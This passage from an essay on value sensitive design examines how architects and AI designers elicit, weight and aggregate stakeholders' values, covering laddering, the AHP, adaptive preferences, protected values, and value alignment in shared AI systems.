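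Some of the people the architect finds will struggle with her questions, because laddering favours those who can put their reasons into words. Some respondents never get beyond one ladder, and a tenant who has dementia or speaks little of the interviewer's language may produce none. Discarding inconsistent AHP answers may then exclude more of the same people, as it did with participants of lower health literacy in the bowel-screening study.

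Children face both obstacles. A six-year-old may say only that the courtyard is fun, so her parents answer for her. They want a courtyard they can see from the kitchen, while she may want the one corner hidden from it. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children who can form their own views the right to express them on matters that affect them. The architect could ask children to photograph the places where they like to play and then talk about the pictures, adapting a method that Pommeranz and colleagues used with adults.

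Nobody can interview future residents, but tenants of older blocks could stand in for them and add useful items to the list, such as space for a pram or a walking frame. Their weights would be less useful, because priorities may shift over sixty years. In *Understanding value change*, Ibo van de Poel points out that values can change after designers have finished their work, which he thinks has major consequences for value sensitive design. Friedman and colleagues describe "multi-lifespan design" for problems that take longer than one lifetime to solve, such as recovery from genocide. For a block of flats, partition walls that later households can move may be enough.

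### From "is valued" to "ought to count"

Suppose the architect manages to ask everyone, and most households want a locked gate to keep out teenagers from the estate next door. Their ladders end in security, and security gets a weight of 0.5. That weight may accurately reflect the residents' wishes, but it does not show that the architect ought to close a path the teenagers have used for years to get to school.

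The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits raised this problem for value sensitive design in 2011. She argued that the approach has no method for distinguishing "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims". Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, agree with her. They accept that stakeholders help designers to see which values matter, and may even suggest how to trade them off. But they call it a naturalistic fallacy to conclude that people should hold a value because they do hold it. (Philosophers often keep that term for a different argument, by G. E. Moore, and call this one the gap between "is" and "ought".)

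Some of the values people report do not seem to be moral ones. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* mentions morning tea and a walk in the woods, which some researchers have listed as values. It proposes that only moral values should override others, while costs and user satisfaction should count only as factors in a trade-off. For the gate, this would put the teenagers' route to school above the residents' convenience, but not clearly above the residents' safety, which is also a moral matter.

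Laddering can help here because it brings out people's reasons, which others can assess. One resident may want the gate because a man once followed her home, and another because he dislikes living near poor people. Even if the architect codes the two reasons separately, she still has to judge which should influence the building.

Jacobs and Huldtgren therefore want each project to adopt an ethical theory and state it at the start. They think a single supreme principle, such as maximising happiness, is too abstract to settle particular cases, and that judging case by case makes decisions hard to justify in public. They prefer a mid-level theory, a small set of principles for one field. People with rival philosophies can often agree on such principles, and designers can make them concrete by specifying where, when, how and to whom they apply. For example, "treat the neighbours fairly" might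 become "do not close a path that people use unless there is another nearby". Jacobs and Huldtgren's candidates include Beauchamp and Childress's principles of medical ethics.

When two principles conflict, somebody still has to balance them, and Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge the criticism that people do this very differently. General weights are a doubtful solution, because the weights Page's students gave to those same medical principles did not predict their views of particular dilemmas. The designer also chooses the ethical theory, and *Ethics and Values in Design*, a review of such approaches, points out how much some of them leave such choices to the designer.

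Conwill, Levis and colleagues (2025) give an example of a declared commitment in *Design Patterns for the Common Good*. They repeat Manders-Huits's charge and respond by taking their values from Catholic Social Teaching, the Church's doctrine on human dignity and society. They identified seven features of social media that uphold its principles, then interviewed 24 technology researchers and practitioners, who generally agreed that the features did so. The interviews tested whether the designs fit the tradition, but could not show that the tradition should guide people who do not share it. Those people can at least see whose values the designers used.

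According to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, resist the demand for a single theory because moral discourse is "rife with disagreement". They offer a list of values that technology often affects, including privacy, autonomy and informed consent, and describe it as an incomplete starting point. Friedman and her colleagues have also become more cautious about whether any values are universal. In a 2013 chapter, Friedman and three co-authors, including Huldtgren, held that some are. Huldtgren later criticised designers for relying on that claim, and the 2019 book gives no definite answer on whether universal values exist.

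Hendry and colleagues defend this openness more generally. They call value sensitive design a "formative framework", which directs designers' attention without prescribing their steps, and argue that an overly specific approach may do harm where it does not fit. This is a good reason not to impose one theory on every project, but it does not help the architect decide about the gate.

The two sides are closer than they may appear. Jacobs and Huldtgren leave each team free to choose its theory, and Friedman and colleagues ask designers to be open about their own values and those the project supports. The architect could satisfy both sides by listing, before the interviews, the kinds of reasons she will not count, such as dislike of a group of people. Residents and neighbours could then challenge her list.

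### People who have learned to expect little

Residents may also ask for too little. A tenant who has lived with damp for twenty years may give warmth a low weight because she has stopped expecting it. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster compared them to the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster was troubled that being unable to get the grapes had changed the fox's taste without his noticing. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to want what one can have, as a retired man might teach himself to prefer a window box to a garden he can no longer dig.

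The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Almost half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about one widow in forty did, although widows in India were an especially deprived group. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in southern India who felt no anger about their lack of clean water until a government programme encouraged them to see it as wrong.

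In a satisfaction survey, a person who expects little seems content and in need of nothing. In the AHP, a tenant from a damp flat has as much influence as anyone else, because each person's weights add up to 1, but her low expectations affect how she distributes them. She may give low rent 0.6 and warmth 0.05, and the architect will conclude that she would rather have a cheap flat than a warm one. In a laddering interview, she may not mention warmth at all.

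The architect could have her spend some time in a warm flat and then repeat the comparisons. If the weights changed, the first set had depended on what she was used to. That would not prove the second set right, since visiting a show flat can also create wishes.

Jacobs proposes a remedy that does not depend on what people ask for. Capability Sensitive Design combines value sensitive design with Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities. These are things everyone should be able to do or be to live with dignity, such as good health, play and control over one's surroundings. Under this approach, designers should bring people up to a threshold on each relevant capability. Jacobs imagines a town hall with two steps and a raised doorsill, which shut wheelchair users out of a place where people make political decisions. On this view the building is unjust even if every wheelchair user in the town has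 given up trying to get in.

Critics call it paternalistic for a philosopher to write such a list for other people. Nussbaum replies that the items are deliberately abstract, so that citizens can decide what each one requires locally, and that the list is open to revision. Jacobs also recommends that philosophers learn from the people concerned, as Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit did when they revised the list after in-depth interviews. This weakens the objection without removing it, because either the philosopher may overrule the interviewees, and so still decides for them, or the list again depends on their low expectations. Alessandra Cenci and Dylan Cawthorne, whose work Jacobs discusses, prefer Sen's version, which leaves the choice of capabilities to public deliberation.

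The architect can apply the idea on a small scale by insisting that every bedroom be warm and dry. She need not tell the tenant that it is wrong to care about the rent, but she should find out whether the warm bedroom will raise it.

### When everything has a price

A minimum standard of warmth is foreign to the way the AHP adds up scores, because a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on any other. Suppose residents compare two fire-protection systems on safety and price. They call safety "extremely more important", so it weighs 0.9 and price 0.1:

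| | Weight | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Price | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| **Total** | | **0.504** | **0.496** |

The less safe system wins, and no answer the residents could give would make Y win instead. Safety would need a weight above 0.909, but with two criteria the strongest answer on Saaty's scale, "extremely", gives it only 0.9.

Part of the problem is the scoring. If the analyst scores each system against the best one, as in the ideal mode, Y wins by 0.91 to 0.87. However, X would win again if it were 91 per cent as safe as Y instead of 85 per cent. The ideal mode changes how much lost safety a low price can make up for, but it does not set a minimum level of safety that a system must meet whatever its price.

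Some trade-offs are unavoidable. A third staircase would make the flats safer, but the money for it would have to come from the rent, the heating or something else people need. Yet many people say they will not trade certain things for money. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called these protected values in 1997. A resident who holds that nobody should save money on fire safety can only tick 9, the top of the scale, and the calculation turns her refusal into an exchange rate of nine to one. Her refusal may be less firm than it sounds, because Baron and Sarah Leshner later found that people often gave up such positions when asked to think of counterexamples.

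Rights are harder to fit into an average, because they protect one person against the combined wishes of everyone else. Suppose a household with a wheelchair user gives step-free access a weight of 0.7 and the other 39 households give it 0.02. The average is 0.037, so a slightly cheaper design without a ramp could easily score higher, even if everyone answered honestly and consistently. But the wheelchair user's claim to enter her own home does not depend on how many neighbours share her concern, so it should not be in the average.

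Some philosophers also doubt that all values can be measured on one scale. Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Suppose a resident cannot say whether a quiet flat is better than a sociable one. If the two were equally good, taking £5 off the monthly rent of the quiet flat should make it better, but she may still be unable to choose. Raz also thought that refusing some comparisons is part of certain relationships, so someone who would give up a friend's company for enough money is a poor friend.

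Ruth Chang agrees that such options may be neither better, worse nor equal, but thinks people can still compare them, because they may stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". The AHP cannot represent either view, because any two total scores are either equal or one is larger. A result of 0.51 to 0.49 would therefore decide the matter for the resident. One could object that she is merely unsure and that a few nights in each flat would settle it. That must often be true, and the £5 test cannot distinguish doubt from parity.

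The best reply for the AHP is that designers should set limits before they weight anything. The architect rejects every design that falls below a minimum on fire safety, access or warmth, and compares only the rest. If both fire systems would let everyone out in time, the architect can reasonably choose the cheaper one. If X would not, the architect rejects it whatever its price. Building regulations already work this way. Friedman and colleagues' survey includes a similar method, value dams and flows, in which strong objections from even a few stakeholders can block a feature.

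Weights cannot determine where the limits should be. If the architect sets them too high, no affordable design will be left, and someone will have to decide which one to lower. A rule that blocks whatever a few people strongly oppose could also protect a prejudice, such as an objection to sharing the courtyard with the teenagers. The designs that pass will differ less in safety than the full set did, so the residents should reweight safety over that smaller range.

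### Values that show only in situations

Even a value that residents are happy to trade may vary in importance. The nurse needs quiet at noon after a shift and may want company on her day off. Pommeranz and colleagues call values "situated" when they guide people in particular circumstances, and argue that a general ranking does not capture this.

One study compared three ways of eliciting values from six people aged 24 to 53. Over a week, each person took and labelled at least ten photographs of things that mattered to them at work and at home. They then filled in a standard questionnaire that measures ten general values, and finally talked through their photographs in an interview.

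Most of the values came up in all three. However, a senior manager talked about results, recognition and pride, although achievement was not among his important values on the questionnaire. A man who had recently started a business scored high on power, but it appeared in neither his labels nor his interview. The photographs brought out meanings that no list would contain, such as the manager's pleasure in a traffic jam, where he could be alone with his music. The researchers themselves matched people's words to the questionnaire's values, and six people are too few to show which method is more accurate.

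Few participants mentioned trade-offs, though one man described giving up a 20-minute journey to work for a job he would enjoy more. The researchers found it hard to learn how important each value was. This is a problem for weighting because the AHP consists entirely of questions about relative importance, and people who do not naturally think in those terms will still answer them.

The architect can name the situation in the question, as in "After a night shift, how much more important is quiet than company?" Asking about three situations would triple the number of comparisons, and she would then have to decide how much each situation counts. Weighting them by how often they occur would be a mistake, because a rare emergency, such as an old man falling in his bathroom and needing a neighbour to hear him, would get almost no weight.

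### Combining values in AI systems

Researchers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, face many of these problems. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 articles published up to November 2023 and found that most considered alignment between only two parties, such as one person and one system. With more people, somebody has to choose how to combine their values, and McKinlay and colleagues think it plausible that different methods will benefit different people.

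Suppose a hundred tenants share an AI assistant that can follow one of two policies. On a scale from 0 to 1, policy A suits 60 of them at 0.9 and the other 40 at 0.2. Policy B suits the 60 at 0.6 and the 40 at 0.5. A has the higher average, 0.62 to 0.56, but B is better under a rule that protects the worst-off, because its lowest score is 0.5 and A's is 0.2. The tenants' answers are the same in both cases, so whoever picks the rule decides which group gets the policy it prefers.

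Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, call aggregation "fundamentally a normative and social choice problem". They think AI systems should model how people negotiate, as when a planner revises a city plan after discussing it with developers, campaigners and residents. They leave open whose values should come first and who should decide. The Pittsburgh food charity at least let participants propose the voting shares.

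Choosing whom to ask matters as much as choosing the rule for combining their judgements. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists values for the algorithms that select what people see on social media, news sites and streaming services. These algorithms affect users, content creators, the companies that run the services, and people who never use them. About 40 people rated the importance of the values, all from member organisations of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. Their ratings helped to refine the list, which the paper does not present as universal. The same ratings would be a poor basis for deciding how much a teenager's privacy should count against a more useful service.

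Stray and colleagues also ask what a recommender should do if it can infer that a user has an eating disorder and she asks for dieting videos. Her request is good evidence of what she wants, and even a perfectly elicited weight would only add more evidence of that. Whether the company may refuse her depends on the likely harm to her and on what gives it the right to overrule her.

Ladders and weights could still be useful. McKinlay and colleagues report that people find it hard to express values outside concrete examples, and that behaviour alone may not reveal them. Laddering could therefore show what users of a particular system mean by "privacy". Pairwise ratings could record each group's priorities before the system was built. Outsiders could later compare this record with how the system behaves and calculate who would gain or lose under another rule.

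The recorded weights would justify less once the system moved to a different situation. McKinlay and colleagues imagine a care robot that needs to act on different values with a patient than with a relative, and may have to switch as it goes from one room to the next. Weights that patients gave for the first room would not justify what the robot does in the second. A large majority's weights also would not justify ignoring one patient's refusal of care.

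McKinlay and colleagues warn that designers and owners may end up with more influence than users, and ask developers to be open about how they combine values. Publishing the weights would help with this only if developers also reported who answered, who did not, and which rule they used to combine the answers.
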